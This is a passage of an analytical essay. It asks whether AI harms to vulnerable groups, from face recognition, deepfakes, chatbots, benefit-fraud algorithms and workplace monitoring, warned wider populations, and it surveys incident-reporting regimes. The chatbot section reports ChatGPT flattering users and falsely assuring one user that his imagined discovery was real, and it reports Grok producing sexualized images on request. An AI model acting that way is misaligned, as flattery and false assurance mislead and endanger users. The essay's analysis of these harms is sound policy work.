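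How people described the warning affected who could learn from it. In 2020 the ACLU published the Robert Williams case under the title *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart*. The title described a real problem, but a white reader could reasonably have concluded that only other people were in danger. A warning that police were arresting people on the basis of a computer match would have applied to everyone whose face was in a searchable file. By 2026 Yu and Wessler were writing that "nobody is safe".

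Detroit's settlement of the Williams case stops its police from seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law. Either rule would have prevented the warrant for Dillon if it had applied in Florida. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). That protection would cover everyone, but the people harmed first had to sue to get it taken seriously.

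Misidentification has spread only partly beyond vulnerable groups. The white victims were not especially powerful. Dillon had earlier arrests for drunk driving and a bar fight, and the officer who came for him insisted that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot. A search of mugshots can falsely match only people whom police have arrested before. But some searches use driving licence photographs or pictures from the internet, and private businesses keep their own files. Killinger was arrested after a match by a casino, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026). As the files grow, more people with ordinary legal protection can be misidentified.

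Shops can cause a milder form of the same harm. From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, mostly in neighbourhoods where white people were a minority. Its staff followed, searched and expelled customers because of bad matches, and one of those they searched was an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years, but other chains, such as the supermarket Wegmans, still scan for accused shoplifters.

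### Live cameras in Britain

The American arrests began with a photograph of a suspect, whereas police using live facial recognition compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) say officers draw up a new watchlist for each deployment, and the program alerts them if a passing face resembles someone on it. An officer then decides whether to stop the person. The force says it immediately deletes faces that match nobody, and deletes the watchlist after the deployment.

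London's Metropolitan Police first tried mass facial scanning at Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture, in August 2016, and returned the next year. Campaigners saw the choice of event as an example of police testing a new tool on Black people. But Leicestershire Police had already scanned rock fans at the Download festival in June 2015. South Wales Police started in June 2017 with the crowds at the Champions League football final in Cardiff, where 2,297 of 2,470 alerts were wrong. All three events had very large crowds in a confined space. Rock and football fans are not a vulnerable group, so British scanning gives premise 1 only weak support.

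The Metropolitan Police also tried the cameras in Soho and Leicester Square in December 2018, only two years after the first trial at Notting Hill Carnival, so shoppers and theatregoers in central London had little time to learn from what had happened at the carnival. University of Essex researchers who studied six of the early trials could verify only eight of the 42 matches as correct.

In October 2025 the force moved its cameras from vans to lampposts in Croydon, with staff monitoring them remotely and officers waiting nearby. More than a fifth of Croydon's residents are Black, compared with about one in seven across London. Over six months the cameras led to 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people who passed. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) mentions one arrest that led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender.

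Police soon planned to use the cameras in richer places. In June 2026 the force said it would install them in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In October it announced that cameras on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, would start in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). Avon and Somerset Police planned to begin on 25 November in Bath, a prosperous and mostly white city, using equipment and advice from South Wales Police.

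Police make a serious case for the cameras. Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, told AFP that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology". *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a Home Office announcement, says the Croydon arrests included people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also cites police figures showing that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21 percent. The arrests are good evidence of a benefit, since each one can be traced to an alert. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the announcement does not compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras.

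On 4 November 2026 the Home Office proposed several new rules:

- A law would require police to use facial recognition proportionately and only where they believe wanted people could be present.
- An independent watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules.
- Police technologies would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
- Police and private businesses, including shops, would each get a legal code of practice.

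The bias tests address misidentification. The other rules regulate scanning but would probably not reduce it much. On a street as crowded as Oxford Street, police could almost always say that a wanted person might be present. The government has also spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales. The cameras had been in Croydon for about three years by the time the government proposed a law, according to Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

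For most passers-by, a scan that police delete at once does little direct harm. The larger danger is in who police may put on the watchlist. Avon and Somerset Police include people who may be at risk of harming themselves, even if they have committed no crime. At Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking their conditions. The other 79 had apparently done nothing wrong that day, though many people will approve of the stops. Police could use the same cameras to find the organisers of a protest if the rules allowed it.

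Facial scanning has come closer to spreading to the general population than any of the policing methods from the colonies, since a banker on Oxford Street goes through the same check as a teenager in Croydon. But it is too early to say it has spread that far, because most British towns still have no facial recognition cameras and being scanned is riskier for some people than for others. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports polling in which most Londoners had concerns about the technology, including errors, racial bias and privacy. The Home Office's own consultation found strong support for it. Both findings can be true if people want the police to catch rapists and also dislike being watched.

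### Better accuracy and more cameras

South Wales is the best example of how fixing errors can help scanning expand. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after they scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping and again at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, finding that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where, and that the force had not properly checked whether its software was biased by race or sex.

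South Wales Police stopped using live facial recognition and, with another force, had the National Physical Laboratory test the program. In 2023 the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at the cutoff the police were using, though it found more false alerts for Black people at lower cutoffs. South Wales Police started using the program again, and three years later it was helping Avon and Somerset Police start too. The test addressed the complaint about bias but not the complaint about being watched while shopping, which applies even if every alert is correct.

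In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces and counted ten false alerts. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black, so the remaining errors still fell very unequally across racial groups. Eliminating all ten errors, however, would not have reduced the number of faces scanned.

Better accuracy can even increase the number of mistakes. If a new program makes 80 percent fewer false matches per search, but police trust it enough to make ten times as many searches, they will get twice as many false matches. FAS warns of this effect. Detecting it requires both the number of errors and the error rate, and American police rarely publish either.

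Bias has been an effective argument for limiting facial recognition because it appeals to people who don't object to surveillance itself. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using the technology, and Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, cites racial bias among its reasons for halting the London cameras. If the government can show that a program treats every group equally, campaigners who relied on bias will have to persuade the same people with a different argument. The Home Office says it has already tested a new program for searching photographs after a crime and found it "highly accurate and without bias". Police can start using it in 2027.

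Training a facial recognition program on more Black faces is like fitting the canary with a gas mask, as in Guinier and Torres's joke. It protects the people whom errors hurt most, and it would be wrong to leave them exposed so that others could benefit from the warning. But it also removes the most visible sign of trouble, and a government may then present facial recognition as safe. Greater accuracy can itself harm some groups. China's government has used facial recognition widely to watch Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, who would be worse off if a program recognised them more reliably.

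The British evidence does not prove that fixing bias caused the expansion. Police wanted the cameras before the laboratory tested them, and the Metropolitan Police began using them regularly in early 2020, three years before the results. Cheaper cameras and support from ministers might have been enough by themselves. The South Wales case shows only that a finding of bias can make a force stop using the cameras and that a clean test can allow it to start again.

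### From the border to the street, and back

In the United States, immigration agents have begun scanning faces on the street even though the technology still makes errors. In 2025 ICE began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases and returns biographical details, including whether the person has been ordered to leave the country. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) quotes internal emails showing that the app relies on the system officials normally use to check travellers entering and leaving the country.

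This is function creep, because agents now use photographs and software from the border to check people on the street, where there is no general duty to identify oneself and citizens can't opt out as they can at an airport. Someone who had followed the airport cameras from the beginning would have known that the government was building a system that could recognise most travellers, but would have had less reason to expect agents to use it in American cities.

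Immigration agents used the app on a large scale in Minneapolis in early 2026, when the government sent thousands of them to Minnesota. The city estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests and cost the community and the city government about $700 million. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, write that agents also targeted people at protests and people watching the arrests. They argue that scanning citizens was built into the method, because agents don't know whether a stranger is a citizen until after the scan.

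Their explanation means that immigrants could give citizens very little warning of the street scans, because both groups began to face them at almost the same time. But a correct match could send an undocumented immigrant to a detention centre, while most citizens could expect to go home. A wrong match could be dangerous for either, and the app has made mistakes. Gurmu and colleagues, who are campaigners, overstate their case when they write that facial recognition programs learn from data in which more than 80 percent of faces are light-skinned. The similar figures in *Gender Shades* described two collections of photographs from before 2018, and companies now disclose very little about their training data. But NIST's measurements of false-match rates support their main worry about Black migrants.

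Scanning protesters is a broader harm than scanning suspected immigrants, because it can discourage people from using a political right. There is little evidence of how often it happens. Techdirt describes a recording in which four officers photographed the face of a driver who had been warning others about ICE, but acknowledges that the recording does not show whether they used Mobile Fortify. So far, use of the app has spread only partially, reaching citizens with ordinary legal protection but mostly in places where agents were already looking for immigrants.

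Face scanning could soon reach many more people. For *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, Cox (2026) obtained a government document about giving a second app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. Their officers could use it to check a person's immigration status by comparing their face with hundreds of millions of photographs. Nathan Wessler of the ACLU told Cox that the system would keep people's data for 15 years and push local officers into immigration decisions they are not trained to make. Ordinary drivers could then be scanned during a traffic stop, using a system that began at the border.

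In Britain, live facial recognition spread from the general public to migrants. Police first used it on festivalgoers, football fans and shoppers, and the Home Office has since extended it to immigration enforcement. Number-plate readers in America, which immigration agents now search, spread in the same direction. The same camera is a greater threat to someone the government can deport than to a shopper with a British passport. The scanning of crowds in Cardiff and Soho was therefore an early warning for migrants in Britain.

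## Deepfakes, chatbots, automated decisions and workplace monitoring

Anyone with a computer can make a deepfake, an AI-generated picture, video or recording that imitates a real person, whereas police need money and usually some legal authority to scan a crowd. Chatbot companies generally release a product to the whole public at once instead of testing it on prisoners first. No authority chooses the first victims of deepfakes or chatbots, so if vulnerable people are harmed first, there must be another reason. Benefit offices and employers are more like Dorothy Allen's caseworker, since they use their systems on people who depend on them for money.

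### Deepfakes

In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" began putting the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos, using software that anyone could download. Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, reported on his video of Gal Gadot and warned that almost anyone would soon be able to make a convincing video of something that had never happened. Seven weeks later, Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news and the internet isn't ready* (2018) presented such videos as the next threat to sites already struggling with false news.

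The law professors Chesney and Citron made more detailed predictions in *Deep Fakes* (2018). In the final version (2019), they expected blackmail, false kidnapping claims backed by fake recordings, and damaging videos of candidates released too late to debunk. They also expected most victims of sexual deepfakes to be women.

Much of what Chesney and Citron predicted has happened. In January 2023 an Arizona mother, Jennifer DeStefano, heard what sounded like her teenage daughter sobbing on the phone while a man demanded a ransom. The daughter was safe, and DeStefano believes the caller had cloned her voice. A year later, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. Chesney and Citron also thought election fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". That prediction is much harder to check because so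 many things affect an election.

The sexual videos drew attention to the software, but Chesney and Citron reasoned mainly from what the software could do and who might benefit from it. Begin and Kremnitzer had reasoned similarly about the Israeli security bill.

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), published by Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection, reported 14,678 deepfake videos online in the summer of 2019, up from 7,964 the previous December. About 96 percent of the videos were pornographic. On five large deepfake pornography sites, everyone depicted was a woman, 99 percent worked in entertainment, and a quarter were South Korean pop singers.

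Women, even rich and famous ones like Gadot, fit the definition of a vulnerable group for this harm, because a fake sexual video usually damages a woman's reputation more than a man's, and in 2017 few laws gave victims any remedy. Actresses were targeted first partly because early software needed many pictures of a face. One paid service asked for 250. Private women soon became victims too. Chesney and Citron mention a man who made a video of a former schoolmate using about 380 photographs from her social media accounts.

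An app called DeepNude then made the process much easier. It went on sale in June 2019 and took 30 seconds to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. It did not work on men, because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. They withdrew it within days, but other people sold copies, some for as little as $1 a photograph.

Six and a half years later, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The Center based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000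 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X restricted the feature on 14 January 2026.

DeepNude was an excellent warning of what happened with Grok, because the harm and the kind of victim were the same. The main difference was that Grok was built into a huge social network. The harm had spread among women and girls, from famous women to those who were less able to fight back.

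### From sexual images to fraud

Deepfakes were a weaker warning of fraud. In March 2019, 15 months after Cole's article, the head of a British energy firm sent $243,000 to a Hungarian account because he thought his German boss had phoned and told him to. The firm's insurer blamed an AI imitation of the boss's voice, but Ajder and colleagues note that nobody released a recording to prove it. A clearer case came in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.

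The sexual videos showed that amateurs could imitate a particular person cheaply, and that taking down a website did not remove the software. They gave little evidence of whether the fakes would fool anyone. Visitors to a deepfake pornography site know that the videos are fake, and DeepNude even put the word "fake" on its pictures, but the images still humiliate the woman shown. Fraud works only if the victim believes the fake. Many fraudsters also use cloned voices instead of the swapped faces used in the sexual videos. In 2019, a company worried about fraud would have learned more from online sellers offering cloned speech at $10 for 50 words.

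The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or nearly $40,000 per complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These figures include scams that used fake profiles and identity documents, so they don't measure deepfakes alone. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* says the true figures could be higher, and that $632 million of the losses came from investment scams, which target people with savings. If the harm is defined as being hurt by a convincing fake of a person, it has partly spread, but losing money to a fake broker is a very different experience from having strangers make fake nude images of you.

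Political fakes overlapped with sexual ones almost from the start. In April 2018 someone circulated a fake sex video of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who had criticised the country's ruling party. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for months after a stroke, and many people thought his stiff New Year's address for 2019 was a deepfake, though forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation. Soldiers who attempted a coup a week later cited his odd appearance. Nothing that had happened to actresses would have suggested that a genuine video could cause harm because people thought it was fake. In a Vice article that year, Cox wrote that political actors might adopt deepfakes in the future but that for now people were using them "to target and harass women".

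### The European ban

A European Union ban on "nudification" systems began to apply on 2 December 2026, almost nine years after Cole's article. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the agreement followed global outrage over Grok. The harm to women had been obvious since 2017, but European legislators banned the tools only after a major company had produced millions of the images. The United States made it a federal crime in May 2025 to publish such images without consent.

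Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the AI Act's new ban on selling or using any AI system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that officials have asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep the apps away from users. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the legislator Michael McNamara describes the people affected as "overwhelmingly women", but the ban also protects men.

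The ban does not cover deepfakes without nudity, such as one impersonating a chief executive. Another rule that took effect the same day requires companies whose AI systems were already on the market to mark their output in a machine-readable form. This may help websites label fakes, but criminals can use software that adds no mark, and a grandmother hearing a fake voice on the phone could not see one.

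### Chatbots

Chatbots come closest to Cohen's canary, because people in good and bad mental health use the same product. In early 2023, a Belgian man who was extremely anxious about climate change died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to an invented character on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued its maker, OpenAI.

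A lawsuit gives one side's account, and suicide rarely has a single cause. But OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company reported that a Californian court had combined a number of such cases into one proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. It asked people to reserve judgement until the facts came out.

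Long conversations can be dangerous because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The same tendency can encourage a suicidal teenager's despair or an accountant's theory that the world is a simulation, although a teenager in crisis is more susceptible.

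Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no known history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that threatened the security of the internet. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT assured him it was. He gave up the idea after checking it with a rival chatbot.

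However, people described as having "no known history" may still have been vulnerable. Psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman who became convinced, while using a chatbot, that she could communicate with her dead brother. She had never been psychotic before, but she had been treated for depression and was very short of sleep.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated the shares of weekly users who show signs of crisis. Platformer converted those shares into numbers of people, using a total of 800 million users.

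| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers are large, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, which is more than four times the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. Roughly one person in 4,000 develops a psychotic illness for the first time each year, so about 200,000 of ChatGPT's users would do so even if chatbots were harmless. A reporter looking for someone with no earlier illness who became psychotic while using ChatGPT will therefore find one whether or not chatbots cause psychosis. OpenAI also says it has to tolerate some false positives in its detection method to catch enough real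 cases.

The figures also do not separate people with a history of mental illness from people without one. To test whether the harm has spread, researchers would need to compare how often first episodes occur among heavy users and among similar people who seldom use chatbots. They could also check whether signs of delusion rose after the flattering update of April 2025 and fell once OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI has the conversations needed for the second test.

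Some remedies protect only the group harmed first. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations that November. Neither change would have helped Brooks, who was 47. Retraining the model, by contrast, affects every user. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 92 percent of a set of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, a 39 percent drop in undesired answers. They disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, so there is no perfect standard for judging the answers.

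Experts had warned of delusions before most of these cases. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built a simple chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s, later wrote that brief contact with it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. The deaths made the danger more vivid, but reporters and politicians mostly treated Setzer's death as a problem of children and companion apps, so an adult using ChatGPT for work could reasonably have not seen that the danger applied to them.

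About two years passed between the Belgian death and Brooks's delusion, but only seven months between the lawsuit that made Setzer's death widely known and Brooks's first question about pi. The harm has spread partially, reaching some people with no known history, often in a milder form. This assessment is provisional because most of the evidence is still individual stories.

### False accusations of benefit fraud

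Governments in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands used automated systems that wrongly treated large numbers of benefit claimants as cheats or debtors. Michigan's unemployment agency began using its system, MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' answers with employers' records and automatically determined that many people had committed fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. People who didn't answer the agency's questions in time could be found guilty by default, even if the agency had sent the questions to an online account they no longer used.

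Australia's Robodebt system made a similar mistake to MiDAS. Both spread a person's earnings evenly over a long period, although people on benefits often work for only part of it. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Robodebt could divide her income by the year's 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had reported no earnings. She would then have to find old payslips to prove that she owed no money.

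In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused parents of cheating on childcare benefit. From 2013 a risk-scoring program helped it choose whom to inspect, and for years one factor was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. The law could also make parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small error or missing document, so families lost tens of thousands of euros. Software that chose families more fairly would not have reduced what they had to repay.

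| System | People affected | Known errors | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2013–2015 | About 40,000 falsely accused | 93% of 22,427 computer-only fraud findings that the state reviewed | $20 million settlement in 2022 |
| Australia, 2015–2019 | About 433,000 | Debts based only on averaging had no legal basis | A$1.76 billion demanded and A$751 million collected |
| Netherlands, to 2019 | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims | No reliable overall rate | At least €30,000 compensation for each victim |

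Michigan's experience could have been a useful warning for Australia. Claimants sued over MiDAS in April 2015, about 17 months before Australia greatly expanded Robodebt. Anyone who had read about the averaging could have seen the same flaw in the Australian plan. But Australian officials had used averaging in individual cases for years before they automated it, and nothing suggests that they copied Michigan. This counts as sideways spread because the harm appeared in another group of claimants, with a lead time of about three years from MiDAS to the expanded Robodebt.

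The government had plenty of warning about Robodebt. Before the scheme began, legal advisers told officials that averaging might be unlawful. People complained loudly and early, and by early 2017 the department admitted that about one in five people who received its letters turned out to owe nothing once they had explained their income. The government still kept the scheme going until November 2019.

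The Dutch tax authority also harmed some people beyond the parents. It kept a separate list of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters, including ordinary taxpayers and business owners, many of whom did not know they were on it. Some could not get a payment plan for their debts because they were listed. But officials used the list during the same years as the childcare program, so the parents' experience gave these taxpayers little time to prepare.

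### Refusals of health cover

Older Americans have made similar complaints about their health insurers. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, families accuse UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to cut off care for patients in private Medicare plans, which provide publicly funded insurance mainly to people over 65. The program predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing her with earlier patients. The families say staff had to keep close to the prediction even when doctors disagreed. UnitedHealth says nH Predict only helps plan care and is not used to decide what the company will pay for.

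The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, based on the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. But they also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. There is firmer evidence that refusals became more common. A Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, though this alone doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the increase.

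Working people with private insurance have been affected too. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had flagged tests that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors approved the refusals in batches. Cigna said the process sped up routine payments.

These programs resemble the benefit-fraud systems but were not derived from them. Cigna had been using its method for more than a decade by 2023, so it started before MiDAS. The company behind nH Predict developed its predictions from patients' recovery records rather than from fraud investigations. Insurers and benefit offices both have a financial reason to deny claims, and the people they deny seldom appeal. This shared pressure is closer to Cohen's canary than to Césaire's boomerang, but it affected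 insured patients and benefit claimants over much the same period.

Cuts to disabled people's home care in Arkansas were probably a better warning for older patients. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care its public health insurance would cover. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Her nurse couldn't explain the result or change it. An older patient's family in 2022 would have recognised her situation much more readily than a false accusation of fraud. They still might not have expected something similar to happen to them, because few people with elderly parents follow disputes about home care in Arkansas.

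Health insurers' refusals have partly spread this kind of harm to people with money and political influence, since retired Americans vote at high rates. The fraud systems gave no meaningful early warning of these refusals, because some of the insurers' methods are older than those systems.

### Workplace monitoring

Amazon measures warehouse work with the scanners that its staff use to handle goods. In December 2023 the French data protection regulator fined the company over its use of the scanner data. The data could alert managers when a worker had been inactive for more than ten minutes, or had scanned one item less than 1.25 seconds after another, which Amazon treated as a sign of possible error.

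Teke Wiggin, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied a less visible use of such software in 2025. He interviewed workers and obtained records from the federal labour board about Amazon's campaigns against trade unions. According to Pluralistic's summary of his findings, Amazon watched workers' social media and could ease its quotas before a union vote so that people felt better about their jobs. Wiggin calls this "algorithmic slack-cutting". Workers would struggle to recognise it as a harm at the time, because it first makes their work easier.

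Cameras analyse where delivery drivers look and how they turn. Pluralistic also describes staffing apps that check whether a nurse has overdue credit card bills and offer her less money for a shift if she does. Nurses are skilled and in short supply, so this use of data already affects people with more bargaining power than warehouse staff. But being in short supply helps a nurse less when she accepts each shift alone, through an app, without knowing what anyone else was offered.

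Doctorow predicted in March 2025 that Amazon's programmers would be next. Two months later, the New York Times reported that some of them thought their jobs were beginning to resemble warehouse work. Managers were raising output targets and pressing them to use AI, and one programmer said his team was about half its former size but still had to produce roughly as much code. The prediction was right about the pressure but less clearly right about the monitoring, since the programmers complained mainly about speed.

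Employers were using computers to monitor office workers before Amazon was founded in 1994. In 1987 the US Congress's technology office published *The Electronic Supervisor*, a study of computers that counted clerks' keystrokes and timed their calls. A 2007 survey by the American Management Association found that 66 percent of the employers questioned monitored internet use, and 45 percent tracked what employees typed or how long they spent at the keyboard. The first warning to well-paid office staff therefore did not come from warehouse workers, though it may have come from low-paid clerks.

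Recent surveys show that office monitoring is common, but not that it is new. The OECD reported in 2025 that 90 percent of the American firms it surveyed used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. In Britain that year, the Chartered Management Institute found that about a third of employers monitored their staff online, and one in seven recorded or reviewed workers' screens. ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, reported that 74 percent of American employers tracked workers online. The surveys used different questions, and ExpressVPN's figure is not far above the 2007 figure for monitoring internet use.

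The consequences of workplace monitoring vary more than the technology does. Office workers can lose their jobs over monitoring data, as when Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in 2024 for faking keyboard activity. But they can also get monitoring reversed quickly. In February 2020, Barclays tested software that told London bankers they had not spent enough time at their desks, and it dropped individual tracking within days after staff complained to a newspaper. Amazon's warehouse workers have complained for years and seldom got a response that fast. The harm has spread to office staff only partially, because it is usually milder for them.

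Doctorow's point about bargaining power would have been a better guide to the connection at the time than the arrival of new software. While programmers are scarce, employers may have keystroke software on programmers' computers without using it to set their pace.

### Dates and outcomes

| Harm | First group | Later group | Lead time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Famous women, 2017 | Women and girls generally, on a huge scale by January 2026 | About 8 years | Sideways spread |
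| Deepfake fraud | Famous women, 2017, through a different harm | Company staff from 2019, then people with savings | 15 months to the first alleged case | Partial spread, on a broad definition of the harm |
| Chatbot delusions and self-harm | People in distress and minors, from 2023 | Some adults with no known history, 2025 | About 2 years | Partial spread, provisional |
| Automated accusations of benefit fraud | Unemployed people in Michigan, 2013 | Benefit claimants in Australia, 2016 | About 3 years | Sideways spread |
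| Algorithmic refusals of care | Disabled people in Arkansas, 2016 | Older people in private Medicare plans, by 2022 | At most 6 years | Partial spread, with no known direct link |
| Workplace monitoring | Clerks in the 1980s, then warehouse and delivery workers | Better-paid office staff | No clear starting date | Partial spread |

Early harms were most useful as warnings when later harms worked in nearly the same way. DeepNude foreshadowed the harm from Grok, and Michigan's income averaging foreshadowed Robodebt, even though the people harmed later lived in different countries and had no contact with the first group.

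## Whether AI incident monitoring can pick up early harms

In 2016, an Australian official could not easily have looked up whether income averaging had gone wrong elsewhere. Claimants in Michigan were already suing over MiDAS, but nobody kept a well-known public list of such failures. Several lists now exist, and governments have begun to require some companies to report incidents. Premise 4 holds only if these systems record a harm while it is still confined to a small or weak group, and someone acts on the record.

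### What each system counts

The AI Incident Database is public and accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. Its founder hoped that developers would learn from AI failures as airlines learn from crash investigations. Contributors submit material, mostly news articles, which human editors group into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 1,460 incidents, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,600 by October. Most contributors pass on an article they happened to read, and 123 named people made 84 percent of all submissions.

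The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor with less human checking. Software groups news articles into clusters, and a language model classifies each cluster as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly have become one, or neither. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards there, and by October the monitor had more than 17,000 entries. Some are duplicates, because the software may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing incidents consistently, but it doesn't require anyone to report them.

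Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score benefit claimants, to report serious incidents to a national regulator. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The clause on rights is the most promising for early warning, since it could cover a program that singles out parents by nationality without physically hurting anyone. But the provider would have to conclude that its own product had contributed to a breach, and DLA Piper reports that companies find the terms confusing.

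Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, does not list it among the delays. But the amendment postponed the rules that make a system high-risk until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those dates, Article 73 has little or nothing to apply to, and Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the delayed duties. Public authorities have even longer to comply. For example, if a benefits office installs a scoring program before December 2027 and nobody changes its design significantly, the office and its supplier have until August 2030. Only nine of the 27 member states had fully appointed their regulators by June 2026, according to Forkast.

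Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A European company may therefore have to report a death linked to a chatbot years before anyone has to report a wrongful benefit cut.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers only "frontier" developers, the few companies that train the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it threatens people's lives. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1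 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this threshold as high.

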